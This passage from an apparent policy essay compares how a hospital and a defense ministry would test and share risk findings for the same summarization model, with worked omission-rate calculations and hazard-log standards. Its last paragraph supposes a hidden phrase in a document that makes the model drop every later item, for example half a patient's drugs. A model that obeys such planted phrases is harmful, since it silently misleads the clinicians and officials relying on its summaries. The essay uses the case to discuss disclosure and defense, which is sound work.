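| Threat model | No | The hospital worries about criminals, the ministry also about foreign intelligence services |
| Withheld test data and trials with users | No | Neither buyer's work resembles the other's |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk | No | Each needs someone with authority over its own use |

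An outside auditor could examine the shared part once for both buyers. The hospital would gain most, because it can't afford specialists who spend weeks attacking a language model. The ministry would still want to repeat some of the work, since its testers have to consider that the company or one of its employees might be hostile.

Each buyer still needs its own private tests, because a general score predicts little about either job. Suppose the company reports that the model leaves out something important in 0.5 percent of summaries. The hospital tries it on 1,000 old cases that the company has never seen and finds a drug missing from 12 letters, or 1.2 percent. The ministry tries it on 1,000 supply reports full of military abbreviations and finds 30 omissions, or 3 percent.

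The model makes more mistakes for the ministry, but more of them might slip through at the hospital. If the hospital writes 150 letters a day and doctors catch 80 percent of the omissions, then

150 × 0.012 × 0.2 = 0.36

letters a day go out with a drug missing, or about one every three days. If the ministry summarizes 500 reports a day and an inventory database catches 99 percent of the omissions, then

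500 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.15

omissions a day remain, or about one a week. The hospital could respond by having software compare the drugs in each letter with the patient's record. The ministry might accept its figure for routine deliveries but not for ammunition. Neither decision would make sense in the shared part of the file.

The two private sections could still follow the same structure. Kapusta and colleagues based their Pentagon framework partly on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and on a related standard for medical software. They also broadened the Pentagon's definition of harm to include any undesirable effect on people, property, the environment, society or the mission, so a missing drug and a missing spare part can go in the same kind of hazard log. The new definition no longer requires the harm to be unintentional, so the log can also include attacks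 that the older military standard would leave out.

Secrecy would cause the most trouble after the sale. American states already face a related problem, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that they exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. But a defense ministry is unlikely to share its reports with a hospital, even on a secure platform.

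Suppose the ministry discovers that a hidden phrase in a document makes the model drop every item after it. The same phrase in a doctor's referral letter could make the model leave out half of a patient's drugs. The ministry could give the company the phrase without revealing where it came from, and the company could fix the fault and record the fix in the shared part of the file. But if enemy forces use the same model, the ministry may prefer to keep the phrase secret, in which case the hospital's patients will bear part of the risk without knowing it.
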